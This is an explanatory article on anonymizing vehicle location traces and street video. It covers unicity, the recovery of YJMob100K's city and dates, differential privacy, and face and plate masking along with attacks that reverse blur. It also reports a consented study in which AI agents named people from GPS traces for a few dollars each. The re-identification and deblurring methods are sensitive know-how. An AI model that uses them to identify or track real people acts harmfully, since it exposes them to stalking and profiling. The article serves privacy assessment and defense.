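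China's rule for cars is the easiest for the blurred clip to meet because it focuses on faces. It is also the only one of these tests that directly penalizes the carmaker for blurring on its servers instead of in the car. The clip could still fail under the broader definition in China's privacy law because of the red coat and the crutch.

### Write down the attacker

All these answers depend on who is trying to identify the woman. Before anyone chooses a blurring tool, an assessor should therefore write down who the attackers might be, what they hold, what they can spend and how long the data must withstand them. The EDPB lists possible attackers, including dishonest employees, partners and neighbors, journalists, police, foreign intelligence agencies, unscrupulous companies and criminals. Not all of them matter in every case. In the earlier case OC v Commission, the CJEU judged a press release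 by what investigative journalists could find out, because they were among its intended readers.

For the clip, the description might look like this, with budgets chosen for illustration:

| Attacker | What they hold | What they can spend | How long the clip must stay safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmaker's employee | Original video and vehicle log | Ten minutes | Until the company deletes both |
| Neighbor | The public clip and daily sight of the street | One evening | As long as anyone remembers her routine |
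| Journalist | The public clip, street imagery and public records | Two weeks and €2,000 | As long as she might be newsworthy |
| Data broker | The whole dataset, named photos and location records | €10,000 of computing | As long as copies exist |

The budget should reflect what success is worth to the attacker and whether they want one particular person or as many people as possible. A broker who spends €10,000 on a dataset of 12,000 people spends less than €1 per person, while a stalker may spend the full €10,000 on one person. A method that costs €50 per person would be too expensive for the broker but cheap for the stalker.

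Developers should consider the time limit as carefully as the budget. A developer who can defend a claim of anonymity for only five years should share the clip on terms that require deletion within that time, and check that recipients comply. An open license lets recipients keep the clip indefinitely, so the claim would have to hold indefinitely too.

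## Treat the location traces

A location trace lists the places where one car, phone or robot has been, with a time for each. It can identify somebody without pictures, as when journalists used Volkswagen's exposed data to follow a mayor's car. Most attackers already know a few places where their target has been. Whether those are enough to pick out the target's trace depends on how many other people were in the same places at the same times.

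### How few points single someone out

Suppose a neighbor knows that a woman's car was at the supermarket on Tuesday between 6:00 and 6:30 p.m. and at the swimming pool on Saturday between 10:00 and 10:30 a.m. The neighbor searches 100,000 unnamed traces, including hers, for any that contain both points. If only one trace does, it must be hers, and it also shows where she went for the rest of the month.

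*Unicity* is the share of people whom a given number of known points singles out in this way. Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2026), in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, define it formally. Let $T_u$ be the set of distinct points, each a place and a time, in the trace of user $u$. Pick a user at random, then pick $m$ points at random from that user's trace and call them $P$. The number of users whose traces contain all these points is

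$$M(P) = |\{v : P \subseteq T_v\}|,$$

and the unicity of the dataset is the probability that only one user fits:

$$U(m) = \Pr[M(P) = 1].$$

Unicity measures only how easily a trace can be singled out. To name the person behind it, an attacker has to get the points from another source, such as receipts, social media posts or ordinary observation. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* (Pintér, 2024) describes a release of New York taxi trips in which paparazzi photographs supplied the points. The photographs often showed the cabs' ID numbers, so anyone could look up where a celebrity had gone.

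*Inference Attacks on Location Tracks* (Krumm, 2007) reports the first thorough experiment in identifying drivers by name from their location traces. Krumm collected at least two weeks of GPS data from each of 172 drivers whose names and addresses he knew. His most accurate program estimated each driver's home as the median of their last destinations before 3 a.m. each day, with a median error of 61 meters. He then looked up the estimated homes in a free online phone directory. With the better programs, he correctly named eight or nine drivers, or about 5%. The rate was low in large part because the directory listed only 33% of the drivers at their own addresses.

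Six years later, de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues (2013), in *Unique in the Crowd*, measured how distinctive the traces themselves were. Their data covered 1.5 million phone users over 15 months and recorded each position only to the nearest antenna and each time only to the hour. Four points were enough to single out 95% of the users.

Critics replied that this would not hold for a whole country, where each person is more likely to match someone else. One of them, El Emam, estimated a unicity of about 1% for some 20 million people and four known points. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) tested how population size affects unicity, using the phone records of a million people. With three points, unicity fell only from 98% among 100,000 people to 93% among a million. El Emam's method effectively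 treats everyone who isn't unique as matching exactly one other person, which makes unicity fall as fast as possible as the population grows. When Farzanehfar and colleagues applied it to their data, it predicted 30% for a million people and two points, but the real figure was about 70%.

Their model predicts 93% for 60 million people and four points, but that is an extrapolation, and they could prove only that the figure is at least 22%. Even that minimum is far above the 5% risk of re-identification that the United Nations' Centre for Humanitarian Data accepts. The figure also depends on the kind of data. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports nearly 75% with four points for phone users in Shenzhen, China, and a ceiling of about 80%, however many points the attacker has.

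### How a hidden city came back

YJMob100K is a public dataset of the movements of 100,000 smartphone users in Japan over 75 days. Its publishers took more care than most. They rounded positions to 500-by-500-meter cells and times to half hours, and they withheld the city's name and the dates (Yabe, Tsubouchi and colleagues, 2024, *YJMob100K*). A review board at New York University decided that the data did not count as human subjects research because the dates and coordinates were missing.

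Mishra and colleagues recovered both the city and the grid's position. To find the city, they counted the records in each cell and compared the resulting map with public population maps of Japan's ten largest cities. They tried all eight possible orientations, because the publishers might have flipped or rotated the grid, and compared blocks of 40 by 40 cells to smooth out irregularities in single cells. Nagoya matched almost perfectly. They then shifted the grid over the map of Nagoya in small steps until the match stopped improving, and report that this located the grid to within meters.

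The publishers could hardly have prevented attackers from finding the city without spoiling the data. Yabe and colleagues had checked the dataset's quality by comparing it with the census, and found a correlation of 0.967 at the level of towns. An attacker can use the same correlation to find the city.

Mishra and colleagues worked out the dataset's hidden dates from patterns of activity. Days with sharp morning and evening peaks were working days, and the weekly pattern showed that day 0 was a Sunday. Five other days, all Mondays or Tuesdays, looked like holidays. The researchers searched the Japanese holiday calendar from 2015 to 2024 for the same sequence and found a single match, starting on September 15, 2019. The Tuesday holiday was October 22, the day of the emperor's enthronement ceremony. Activity collapsed on day 27, which the dataset's documentation attributed to a natural disaster,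 left unnamed to preserve anonymity. In the recovered calendar, that day is October 12, when Typhoon Hagibis struck. Peaks at an exhibition center also coincided with six known events, including the Nagoya Motor Show.

With the real map and calendar restored, an attacker can use ordinary knowledge about a person. One known point singles out about 13% of the users, two points about 97%, and three or more close to 100%. Two points single out a larger share of people here than in the records of a million people, probably because this dataset is smaller and more precise.

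Home and workplace are easier to learn than random points. Mishra and colleagues took a user's home to be the most visited cell between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and the workplace to be the most visited cell between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. About 68% of users had a home-work pair that nobody else shared, and about 88% shared theirs with at most four others. Adding each user's most visited other place raised the unique share to 91%. Among users who had been in cells with sensitive places, such as hospitals, places of worship and political offices, the three such cells they visited most were enough to single out more than half.

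Mishra and colleagues deliberately named nobody, and they reported the problem to the dataset's publishers and to Japan's privacy regulator. Their figures therefore show how easily someone who already knows a person could find that person's trace. Putting a name to an unknown trace is harder with this dataset, because a 500-meter cell in a city contains many homes.

### From a trace to a name

Precise GPS data makes the second route possible, and with AI it takes little effort. For *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) recruited 43 people in Switzerland who agreed to let the researchers try to identify them. For each person, they generated three weeks of artificial GPS points around the true home and, where there was one, the true workplace. They added gaps, measurement errors and invented leisure stops. AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 received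 these points and nothing else about the person. The agents worked out the likely home and workplace, looked for matching people in public sources, and stopped when the evidence was too weak.

The researchers had searched the web and found that 25 of the 43 people could be identified. The agents named 18 of those 25, or 72%, and gave only one wrong name. An attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24 on average, with no human help. At that price, a data broker with €10,000 could try to identify more than 4,000 people. Results like these make it harder to call a precise location trace anonymous under the GDPR.

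Krumm's 5% is a share of all his drivers, while the comparable figure here is 18 of 43, or 42%. Among only the drivers whom the phone directory listed at their addresses, Krumm's best result was about 16%, compared with 72% here. The gap is large either way, but Krumm's test was harder because his data came from real drivers, who sometimes parked at a distance from their homes, while the artificial points here were designed to cluster around the right address.

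Thees and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's other limits. The sample was small and easy to recruit rather than representative, and 33 of the 43 participants appeared by name on a company website. The agents could consult a Swiss register that shows how many dwellings a building has, and not every country offers one. Each case ran only once, and the study didn't compare the agents with a human investigator. Real traces might be harder to identify because they contain more errors, or easier because they show real hobbies and habits. The researchers withheld their instructions to the agents, so outsiders can't repeat the test exactly. The results show that the attack works on some people at a trivial price, but a carmaker can't use them to estimate what share of its customers a broker could name.

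### Cutting and coarsening

*Deleting the ends of trips* is the obvious defense, because they show where people live. Krumm deleted every point within a circle around each driver's home, and shifted each circle at random so that an attacker couldn't find the home by guessing the center of the gap. Without any protection, his best program found 22 of the 172 home addresses. It still found some when the circle had a radius of one kilometer, and failed completely only at two kilometers. Trimming a few hundred meters therefore makes the attack harder but doesn't stop it. Trimming only around the home also leaves the workplace, the school and the clinic in the data. Cutting both ends of every trip would hide these too, but it would delete many short trips entirely.

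*Coarser grids* work well against an attacker who wants an address. When Krumm rounded all positions to a five-kilometer grid, none of his programs found any homes. Recording positions less often also helps. In an earlier study he cites, recording one point every four minutes instead of every minute cut the share of homes found from 85% to 40%.

Coarsening protects much less against someone who already knows a few points from a trace. De Montjoye and colleagues found that uniqueness falls only with about the tenth root of the resolution, so data ten times coarser keep about 79% of their uniqueness, and halving it takes data roughly a thousand times coarser. YJMob100K fits this pattern, since two points single out 97% of its traces despite its 500-meter cells.

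*Splitting traces* means giving the car a new code for every day or every trip, so that nobody can combine what they know about its movements on Tuesday and Saturday. The neighbor from the supermarket example would have to match each point separately. In YJMob100K, one point was enough to single out 13% of users, rather than 97%, and a successful match would expose one day instead of 75.

Splitting a trace can fail in two ways. If each piece starts where the last one ended, anyone can rejoin them, so the company should cut the trip ends before it splits the trace. A single commute also contains both a home and a workplace, and that pair alone was unique for 68% of users. To make rejoining harder, researchers have proposed *mix zones*, areas where several vehicles swap codes so that an observer can't tell which vehicle is which afterward. These zones need enough traffic to work, because if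 only one car passes through at night, its new code is easy to match to its old one.

*k-anonymity* requires each record to look the same as at least $k-1$ others. A publisher achieves this by making details vaguer or deleting them. This often works for ages and postal codes, but a long location trace rarely has close matches. About 88% of the people in YJMob100K belonged to a group of five or fewer that shared a home and workplace, so for $k = 6$ the publisher would have to blur or delete that pair for all of them, then deal with their other destinations.

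The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. If all six people in a group spent the afternoon at the same dialysis center, an attacker who knows the target is in the group learns where they were without having to pick them out. *Geo-Indistinguishability* (Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) adds that hiding a true location among $k$ possible ones relies on assumptions about the attacker, because anyone who can rule out some of the candidates gets around it. *Enhancing Privacy in Car Data* (Singer, 2023), which tried several of these methods on data from a German carmaker, illustrates how two releases can each be 2-anonymous and still reveal sensitive information when combined. Car fleets produce new data every day, so repeated releases are normal for them.

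### Noise with a guarantee

*Differential privacy* limits how much one person's data can change a published result, whatever the attacker knows. Take two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in the data of one person. A randomized procedure $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results $S$,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

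The smaller epsilon is, the less anybody can learn about whether and how that person took part. Delta allows for a small probability that the bound fails, and in the strictest version delta is zero.

The usual way to protect counts is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution. If one car can change a count by at most one, noise with an average size of $1/\varepsilon$ is enough. Suppose 1,200 cars pass an intersection in an hour. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the published count is off by two cars on average, which is too small an error to matter for traffic planning.

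But a car passes more than one intersection. *Sub-optimal Learning in Meta-Classifier Attacks* (2024) explains that the epsilons of separate releases from the same data add up. If each car can appear in 50 counts a day and the day's total epsilon must stay at 0.5, each count gets an epsilon of 0.01 and an average error of 100 cars. That error is tolerable for the intersection with 1,200 cars, but it makes the count useless for a side street with 15. If the company publishes such counts every day for a year, the total epsilon grows further.

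A promise of differential privacy therefore means little unless the company states the total epsilon and whether it protects a single trip, a day of driving or a car's whole history. Protecting a single trip is much easier than protecting the whole history. In 2025, the US standards agency NIST finalized guidelines for evaluating such promises, partly because vendors may claim that their software makes re-identification impossible.

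Differential privacy suits results about many people. It doesn't help a driver who wants to send an approximate position and get back a list of nearby charging stations. As Andrés and colleagues point out, the result would have to look almost the same wherever the driver was, so the list would be worthless. They proposed *geo-indistinguishability* instead, which makes nearby places hard to tell apart but lets distant ones remain distinguishable. A procedure $A$ satisfies it if, for any two locations $x$ and $x'$ at a distance $d(x,x')$ and every set of possible reports $S$,

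$$\Pr[A(x) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon\, d(x,x')}\,\Pr[A(x') \in S].$$

Here epsilon has a unit, such as "per meter". At 0.002 per meter, a report is at most 1.2 times as likely to come from one house as from another 100 meters away. For two places five kilometers apart, the maximum ratio is about 22,000, which gives practically no protection but lets the service find the right part of town. *Geo-Graph-Indistinguishability* (2020) adapts the idea to road networks.

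To achieve this, the car reports a random point $z$ near its true position $x$, drawn from the planar Laplace distribution, whose density is

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\pi}\, e^{-\varepsilon\, d(x,z)}.$$

The average distance between the report and the truth is $2/\varepsilon$, or 1,000 meters for an epsilon of 0.002 per meter. A single report therefore hides a house well. But now suppose the car reports its position each night from the same driveway, with fresh noise each time. The error along each axis, north–south and east–west, has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3}/\varepsilon$, or 866 meters. Errors in different directions partly cancel out, so the average of $n$ independent reports is more accurate by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. After 100 nights an attacker's error per axis is

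$$\frac{866}{\sqrt{100}} \approx 87 \text{ meters.}$$

That is not much worse than what Krumm got from data without any noise.

The formal guarantee weakens too, because the epsilons of the 100 reports add up to 0.2 per meter. To keep the total at 0.002, each report would need an epsilon of 0.00002 and would be off by 100 kilometers on average. *Reconstruction Limits for Repeated Differentially Private Aggregates* (Zhang, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the corresponding problem for repeated averages over a group. Repetition helps the attacker if the amount of noise in each average stays the same, but if the publisher adds enough noise to stay within a fixed total privacy budget, the extra noise cancels or outweighs the gain.

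The car could also pick one false position for its home at random and report that every night. An attacker would then gain nothing from averaging the reports. However, the repeated position would link the reports from all the nights to each other, and the trips that start around it would still reveal the neighborhood.

### What noise did to YJMob100K

Mishra and colleagues tried this kind of protection on the Nagoya data. They first applied geo-indistinguishability to every point, with a radius of one kilometer. Nagoya was still clearly the best match among the ten cities. More noise made the estimates of people's homes less accurate, but only to a limited extent, because users keep returning to the same places.

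They next used randomized response, in which each record keeps its true cell with a certain probability and otherwise shows a random one. An epsilon of 2 or less per record made people's homes and workplaces much harder to find, but badly distorted the map of where the population was at a given time. With an epsilon of 6 or more, the map was accurate again, but people's homes and workplaces could also be located accurately again.

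An epsilon of 6 gives little protection. On the dataset's full grid of 40,000 cells, only about one record in 100 would show the true cell. But the average user has more than 1,100 records, so about 11 would show the true cell, and many of those would show the home. The false records would be scattered over the whole region and seldom fall twice in the same cell, so the cell that keeps recurring would be the home.

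In a final test, they scrambled the grid separately for each user, which made the data almost useless for analysis. Nagoya was still the most likely city.

They conclude that current methods can't protect such data without ruining them. Their results support this for noise added to individual points, but they did not test differentially private counts. They also left out PrivTrace, which generates artificial traces with a privacy guarantee for whole trajectories, because it needs a great deal of computation with so many cells.

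### Synthetic traces and aggregates

A *synthetic trajectory* model learns how people move from real traces and generates new ones. Companies that want to share data find this attractive because no synthetic trace belongs to a real person. But the model can memorize parts of its training data and reproduce them. *Privacy Evaluation of Generative Models for Trajectory Generation* (2026) shows that membership inference, an attack that determines whether a given record was used to train a model, is feasible against such models. Membership alone can be sensitive if, for example, all the training traces came from customers of one clinic's shuttle service.

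Many developers support their privacy claims by measuring how far each synthetic trace lies from the closest real one. This catches straightforward copies, but a generator can still reveal a person's habits through many traces that each differ a little from the original. *A Dual Perspective on Synthetic Trajectory Generators* (2026) recommends testing privacy by attacking the data instead. It uses membership inference and *trajectory-user linking*, which tries to assign a trace to the person it came from. A developer can also train the generator with differential privacy, which limits what it can memorize but makes the traces less realistic, and realism is already a weak point. Yabe and colleagues cite studies in which synthetic data had trouble reproducing reasonable trip lengths and the flow of traffic at intersections, which are much of what a carmaker would want from the data.

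*Aggregates*, such as the number of cars on each road in each hour, contain no individual traces. They protect people well when the counts are large, but if the count for a dead-end street at 3 a.m. is one, everybody who lives there knows whose car it was. Publishers often suppress small counts, but an attacker may be able to recover one by subtracting the published counts from a total. Counts that are harmless individually can also be risky together. An attacker who knows someone's routine can check whether the counts are slightly higher wherever that person would have been, and *Sub-optimal Learning in Meta-Classifier Attacks* notes that the risk increases with the number of cells and times in which the person appears. Adding differentially private noise to the counts limits this risk if the publisher keeps track of the total epsilon.

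### Which uses survive

Beckert and Metzger (2025) conclude in *Collection and Use of Digital Mobility Data* that anonymization of mobility data does not exist in practice. The evidence supports this for individual traces, but the conclusion is too broad for counts, and they rate aggregation as strong protection in their own overview.

The right treatment depends on whether the user of the data needs to know about many cars or about one. A traffic planner wants to know how full a road is and how fast the cars on it are going. Krumm observed that planners lose little if the last few hundred meters before each home are missing, since they have little interest in speeds on residential streets. Adding noise to individual positions would do more harm, because software could no longer tell which road a car was on. The planner should therefore compute totals from accurate positions on a protected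 server, then add noise to the totals.

YJMob100K had the opposite purpose, which was to let researchers predict where individual people would go next, so the data had to preserve each person's routine over weeks. An attacker can use that routine to recognize the person. A carmaker has the same problem if it wants to study how one household charges its car over a year or how a driver's habits change with age.

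| Use | What the data must preserve | Protection that leaves them useful |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic counts on main roads | Large totals | Differentially private counts |
| Typical speeds on a road | Accurate positions in mid-trip | Cut trip ends, then noise on the averages |
| Choosing sites for charging stations | Demand by district | Counts in large cells, with noise |
| Predicting a person's next destination | The routine of one person | None that reliably hides the person |
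| Following one car's battery for a year | A long history of one car | Removing locations, if the study can do without them |

In the last two cases, a company that needs the locations should treat the traces as personal data and restrict who can use them.

### Short clips instead of whole drives

Much of the training data for self-driving cars doesn't require a long location trace. To learn how to react to a cyclist, a model needs precise positions and motion for perhaps 20 seconds, during which a car at 30 kilometers an hour covers less than 170 meters. It doesn't need the trip's starting point or the same car's location the next morning.

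A clip like this contains no pair of home and workplace, unless the two are very close together, and no repeated visits that an attacker could average. An exact position and time will single out a clip even more reliably than the half-hour cells of YJMob100K singled out a trace. But someone who already knows that the car was there at that moment learns only what the clip contains, and nothing about the rest of the driver's life. Neither Mishra and colleagues nor Farzanehfar and colleagues tested short clips, so their figures don't give a re-identification rate for them.

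The advantage disappears if the clips fit back together. A hundred clips with the same vehicle code are a trace with gaps, and clips with exact times and overlapping routes can be just as easy to connect. A developer who wants to release clips should therefore:

- take few clips from each drive, far enough apart that one doesn't lead to the next;
- leave out the beginning and end of the trip, by a margin based on how densely people live there;
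- give every clip a new random code, and keep no table that connects them;
- replace coordinates with positions relative to the start of the clip, and the exact time with something like "weekday morning";
- check that file names, upload times and serial numbers don't restore the connection.

Even without coordinates, a clip's images or speed pattern may reveal where it was recorded. Splitting recordings into short clips also doesn't, on its own, protect the people filmed, because a pedestrian's face is as recognizable in 20 seconds of video as in an hour.

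## Hide faces and number plates

Developers usually mask faces and number plates in street video before they publish it. As Wei, Yu and Zhao explain in *Face De-Identification* (2026), special optics can suppress a person's identity inside the camera. But these optics have tight limits on resolution, speed and power, so most developers still rely on software.

### The procedure

Software first detects faces and plates by drawing a box around each one it finds in a frame. Small faces are the hardest to find, partly because some detectors shrink large images before processing them. *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025) describes a remedy in which the detector searches the image in separate tiles and at several scales.

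Detectors often lose a face when the person turns sideways or passes behind something, so the second step is to track each face across frames. Weerasinghe, Ge and colleagues (2025) did this in *EgoEMS* for footage of simulated medical emergencies. After a first round of blurring, they ran another face detector and then a tracker that followed each face forward and backward in time. Tracking extends the mask to frames where the detectors missed the face.

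Developers then enlarge each region, because a tight box can leave part of the face uncovered. Hughes and colleagues add only 15%, so that the blur doesn't spread to the workers' hands, which robots are supposed to learn from. The software then blurs the region, fills it with a plain color or replaces the face with a synthetic one.

Finally, people check the result, which is slow. *Ego4D* (2021), a large collection of first-person video, reports that 500 hours of footage took about 780 hours of manual work. At that rate, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need 78 years for the 100,000 public hours of Human-1M.

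### What driving datasets do

*nuScenes* (2019) has 1.4 million images, too many to mask by hand. It used automatic detectors with a very sensitive threshold, which produces many false detections, and kept only detections that overlapped an already labeled pedestrian or vehicle. This avoids masking other parts of the image by mistake, but a correctly detected face would also stay unmasked if nobody had labeled the person, such as someone at an upstairs window.

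Audi's driving dataset, A2D2, is anonymized with a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to a class. *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation* (Buettner, Azer and Flohr, 2026) reports that number plates and pedestrians' whole heads are blurred.

*Argoverse 2* (2023) masked faces and plates by hand, replacing each with a five-by-five grid of squares, each in the average color of the pixels beneath it. The masking also covered people outside the area that the dataset labels, such as someone sitting on a porch ten meters from the road. The company kept the raw data but didn't publish it. *MUSES* (2024) also drew the masking boxes by hand, then checked each image.

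Manual work on this scale is hardly possible for the newest collections. NVIDIA's driving dataset of October 2025 contains 1,727 hours of driving from 25 countries, filmed with seven cameras at 30 frames a second, which comes to about 1.3 billion frames. In the license, the company says it has made "reasonable efforts to anonymize the Dataset". It forbids users to identify anyone or follow a plate across frames, and requires them to report any part that isn't sufficiently anonymized. These terms are useful, but an assessor can't learn from them how many faces remain visible.

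### How many faces and plates the software finds

Buettner and colleagues made the most detailed recent comparison, testing their own tool, FM-Anonymize, against four others. FM-Anonymize uses SAM 3, a general model that outlines objects that match a text prompt, so they didn't have to train a detector for faces or plates. SAM 3 finds people and vehicles, then searches an enlarged picture of each vehicle for plates and occupants. Another model estimates which way each head is facing, and the tool blurs the head from hair to chin unless only the back is visible. It fills plates with white.

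A face or plate counts as *protected* if the tool masks at least 80% of the box that annotators drew around it. This measures the area covered, not whether anyone could still recognize the person. The rule is also strict for some mask shapes, because an ellipse that just fits inside the box covers only 79% of it.

The researchers used 300 labeled images of their own, with 349 faces and 610 plates, and PP4AV, a public benchmark of 3,203 driving images with 3,597 faces and 7,787 plates. In the table, a false positive is a masked region where the annotators marked no face or plate.

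| Tool | Faces protected, own images | Plates protected, own images | Faces protected, PP4AV | Plates protected, PP4AV | False positives on PP4AV, faces / plates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FM-Anonymize | 97.1% | 93.4% | 97.8% | 95.5% | 6,439 / 7,333 |
| UrbanAnonymizer | 93.7% | 73.0% | 82.1% | 87.9% | 46,097 / 1,028 |
| deface (faces only) | 96.6% | – | 15.9% | – | 5,040 / – |
| EgoBlur, default threshold | 42.7% | 40.7% | 1.7% | 13.0% | 110 / 16 |
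| EgoBlur, lower threshold | 59.9% | 63.8% | 3.8% | 34.1% | 1,554 / 324 |
| Autoware anonymizer | 10.6% | 34.9% | 2.7% | 34.5% | 501 / 1,079 |

EgoBlur works better than its 1.7% on PP4AV suggests, because the benchmark's boxes enclose the whole head, while most detectors look for the face. Even after Buettner and colleagues enlarged every tool's regions to compensate, deface located 85% of the faces but covered only 16% of them well enough to count. The team's own images give a fairer comparison of face detection, although the team had also used them to set FM-Anonymize's thresholds.

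EgoBlur protected fewer than half of the faces and plates there too. Its developers built it for footage from research glasses, and its default setting avoids false positives but causes many misses. *CoopScenes* (2024) found a similar gap on another driving dataset. EgoBlur found 63% of identifiable faces and 71% of readable plates, while a detector that the researchers had tuned on their own footage found 96% and 98% with the same amount of unnecessary blur. Both teams compared EgoBlur with a tool they had built themselves, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason.

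A detector that works well on one kind of footage may work poorly on another. RetinaFace, a widely used face detector, found more than 99% of faces in a sample of typical frames from *The Visual Experience Dataset* (2024). It found only 25 to 30% in footage from the camera hats of Hughes and colleagues, because those cameras record many faces from above and at the distorted edge of the image. A developer therefore has to measure recall, the share of faces or plates that the tool covers, on a sample of the footage to be released.

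False positives matter less than misses in street video. FM-Anonymize wrongly masks about two regions per PP4AV image as faces and about two more as plates. Buettner and colleagues accept this because a false positive hides a few pixels, whereas nobody can undo the release of a missed face. False positives can matter more in robot data, where the hidden pixels may show a hand at work. Hughes and colleagues could have set their detector to find 88% of faces, but they chose a setting that finds 77% and produces a quarter as many false positives. They rely on tracking to cover many of the faces the detector misses.

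### Faces under eight pixels

FM-Anonymize missed 80 faces on PP4AV. By the researchers' count, 58 were less than 8 pixels wide, 12 were facing away from the camera, and four were missed because the tool covered too little of the bounding box. Another three were errors in the benchmark's labels, which leaves three that the tool should have found.

The tool deliberately leaves faces under 8 pixels unblurred. Buettner and colleagues assume a face is 16 centimeters wide with eyes 6.3 centimeters apart, so a face 20 pixels wide in the image has eyes about 8 pixels apart. They cite research in which people could no longer recognize unfamiliar faces at 10 pixels. They set the limit well below 20 pixels because the tool can only estimate a face's size. Without this limit and its other exemptions, the tool missed 37 fewer faces but produced 28,199 more false positives, about 760 for each additional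 face found.

That argument is good if the viewer is a stranger who has only the face to go on, but weaker if the viewer is a neighbor. The researchers concede that the limit doesn't guarantee anonymity against acquaintances or recognition software. By their proportions, a person with an 8-pixel face is about 60 pixels tall, so a red coat and a crutch may still be visible. Body shape or gait can also identify people.

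### What a small miss rate adds up to

A tool that protects 97.8% of faces would miss 22,000 in a collection of a million. If the missed faces had the same mix of sizes as those missed on PP4AV, about 16,000 would be smaller than 8 pixels and 6,000 would be larger.

Video creates a further problem, because the same person appears in many frames. Suppose a detector misses a face in only 0.5% of frames, and a pedestrian is visible in 50 frames, which takes less than two seconds. If each miss were independent of the others, the chance of at least one exposed frame would be

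$$1 - 0.995^{50} \approx 0.22,$$

or 22%.

In practice, misses are correlated, because whatever hid a face from the detector in one frame is usually still there in the next. A man standing in deep shade with a scarf over his chin stays hard to detect until he moves. In the extreme case, the detector would miss 0.5% of people in all 50 of their frames and never miss anyone else. The average number of exposed frames would be the same as if misses were independent, but a few people would be visible in every frame.

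The measurements show this clustering. In an audit of the hardest sessions in *The Visual Experience Dataset*, RetinaFace found just over 87% of faces, compared with over 99% in typical frames. The researchers chose it because most other detectors did worse on children and people who weren't white, so the same groups may be exposed repeatedly. Tracking fills isolated gaps, but it can't help someone the detector never finds. An assessor should therefore ask how many people are exposed in at least one frame, as well as what share of faces the tool missed.

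### How attackers undo a weak mask

Even when the software finds a face, blurring or pixelating it may not hide who it is. McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016), in *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*, showed that an attacker can identify people without restoring the picture. They trained a neural network on blurred or pixelated photographs of known people. Among 40 people, it identified 57% of faces blurred by YouTube's tool and more than 95% of pixelated faces, compared with 2.5% for random guessing. Among 530 celebrities, it identified 57% of faces pixelated in squares of 16 by 16 pixels. The attacker needs a list of candidates with photographs, which an employer or a social network has.

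Newer attacks do restore the picture. Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Blur*, start from the fact that blurring spreads the details out but doesn't delete them. Let $y$ be the published blurred image, $G$ the blurring program and $p$ its settings. The attacker looks for the image that the program would turn into the published one:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \lVert y - G(x,p) \rVert.$$

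A computer starts with random noise as its guess, then repeats three steps 5,000 times: it blurs the guess, compares the result with $y$ and adjusts the guess. The researchers tested the method on number plates, digits and house numbers, partly to avoid identifying real people. The method raised the share of characters that a plate reader got right from 35% to 88% on lightly blurred plates, and from 26% to 60% on somewhat more blurred ones. If errors are independent, the reader would get a whole seven-character plate right about 41% of the time at 88% accuracy per character, and about 3% of the time at 60%. Even a partial plate narrows the search if the car's model and color are visible.

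The attacker has to know the blurring program, its settings and the exact area it blurred, but some publishers disclose much of this. *UrbanIng-V2X* (2025) states the size of its blur and publishes the boxes around faces and plates so that others can insert synthetic replacements. Mahloujifar and colleagues also used a mild blur on the plates, so their results don't show that a much heavier one could be reversed.

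The same attack failed on pixelated plates. Pixelating an image twice gives the same result as doing it once, so the pixelated image is already a solution to the equation, along with countless others. But a classifier can still recognize what a pixelated image shows without reversing the pixelation. When the researchers trained one on images reduced to four by four squares, it read 84% of handwritten digits and 55% of digits from house numbers. The five-by-five grid in *Argoverse 2* keeps 25 colors per face. Neither team tested that grid on street images, but an attacker with a short list of candidates might learn something from it about who is pictured.

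Filling the whole region with one color avoids most of these problems and only slightly reduces accuracy in ordinary training. In the same study, an image classifier trained on pictures with faces replaced by their average color lost 0.5 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 0.9 for Gaussian blur. A constant color, such as the white that FM-Anonymize puts on plates, removes even the average, so an attacker has nothing to combine across frames.

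### Blur or a synthetic face?

A plain patch or heavy blur causes problems if the model has to learn from people's heads, for example to predict whether a pedestrian has seen the car. A synthetic face can keep the head's direction while changing who the person appears to be. FM-Anonymize can optionally generate one, using the estimated pose as a guide. It starts from the blurred head, so the image generator never receives the original face.

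Buettner and colleagues compared this with their own blur and with their reproduction of LDFA, a 2023 image-generation method. To measure how identifiable the faces remained, they had a face recognition program try to match the anonymized faces to the originals. To measure usefulness, they ran software that locates body keypoints, such as the nose and elbows, on the anonymized images and scored how closely the results matched those from the original images.

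| Method | Rank-1, own images | Rank-1, PP4AV | Keypoint precision, own images | Keypoint precision, PP4AV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FM-Anonymize, blur | 4.0% | 3.3% | 54.1 | 39.9 |
| FM-Anonymize, synthetic face | 6.2% | 6.4% | 79.6 | 68.3 |
| LDFA, as reproduced | 64.9% | 78.5% | 94.3 | 89.7 |

The gallery of their own images held 225 faces, so a random guess would be right 0.4% of the time. The program matched even the blurred faces more often than that. Many of its matches were faces the tool had failed to mask, including 20 of the 37 it matched on PP4AV after blurring. Better detection would therefore protect more of these people than a heavier blur would.

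LDFA also missed 38 of the 225 faces. The program matched all 38, as well as 58% of the faces LDFA had replaced. LDFA's high keypoint score may partly reflect how little it changed. Buettner and colleagues caution that they compared whole systems, with different detectors and masked regions, so the result doesn't isolate the quality of the generated faces.

This attacker has an unusual advantage, similar to that of an employee with access to the originals, because the gallery contains the same frames that the tool anonymized. In a second test, the researchers used pictures of the same people taken five frames later, and the program matched 6.8% of synthetic faces and 2.5% of blurred ones. But it matched only 18.6% of unmodified faces, so the test was too hard to show much about the defenses. Unlike McPherson and colleagues, the researchers didn't retrain the program on masked faces. *HYDRO*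 (2026) warns that generated faces can retain traces of the original that a model trained for the purpose can exploit.

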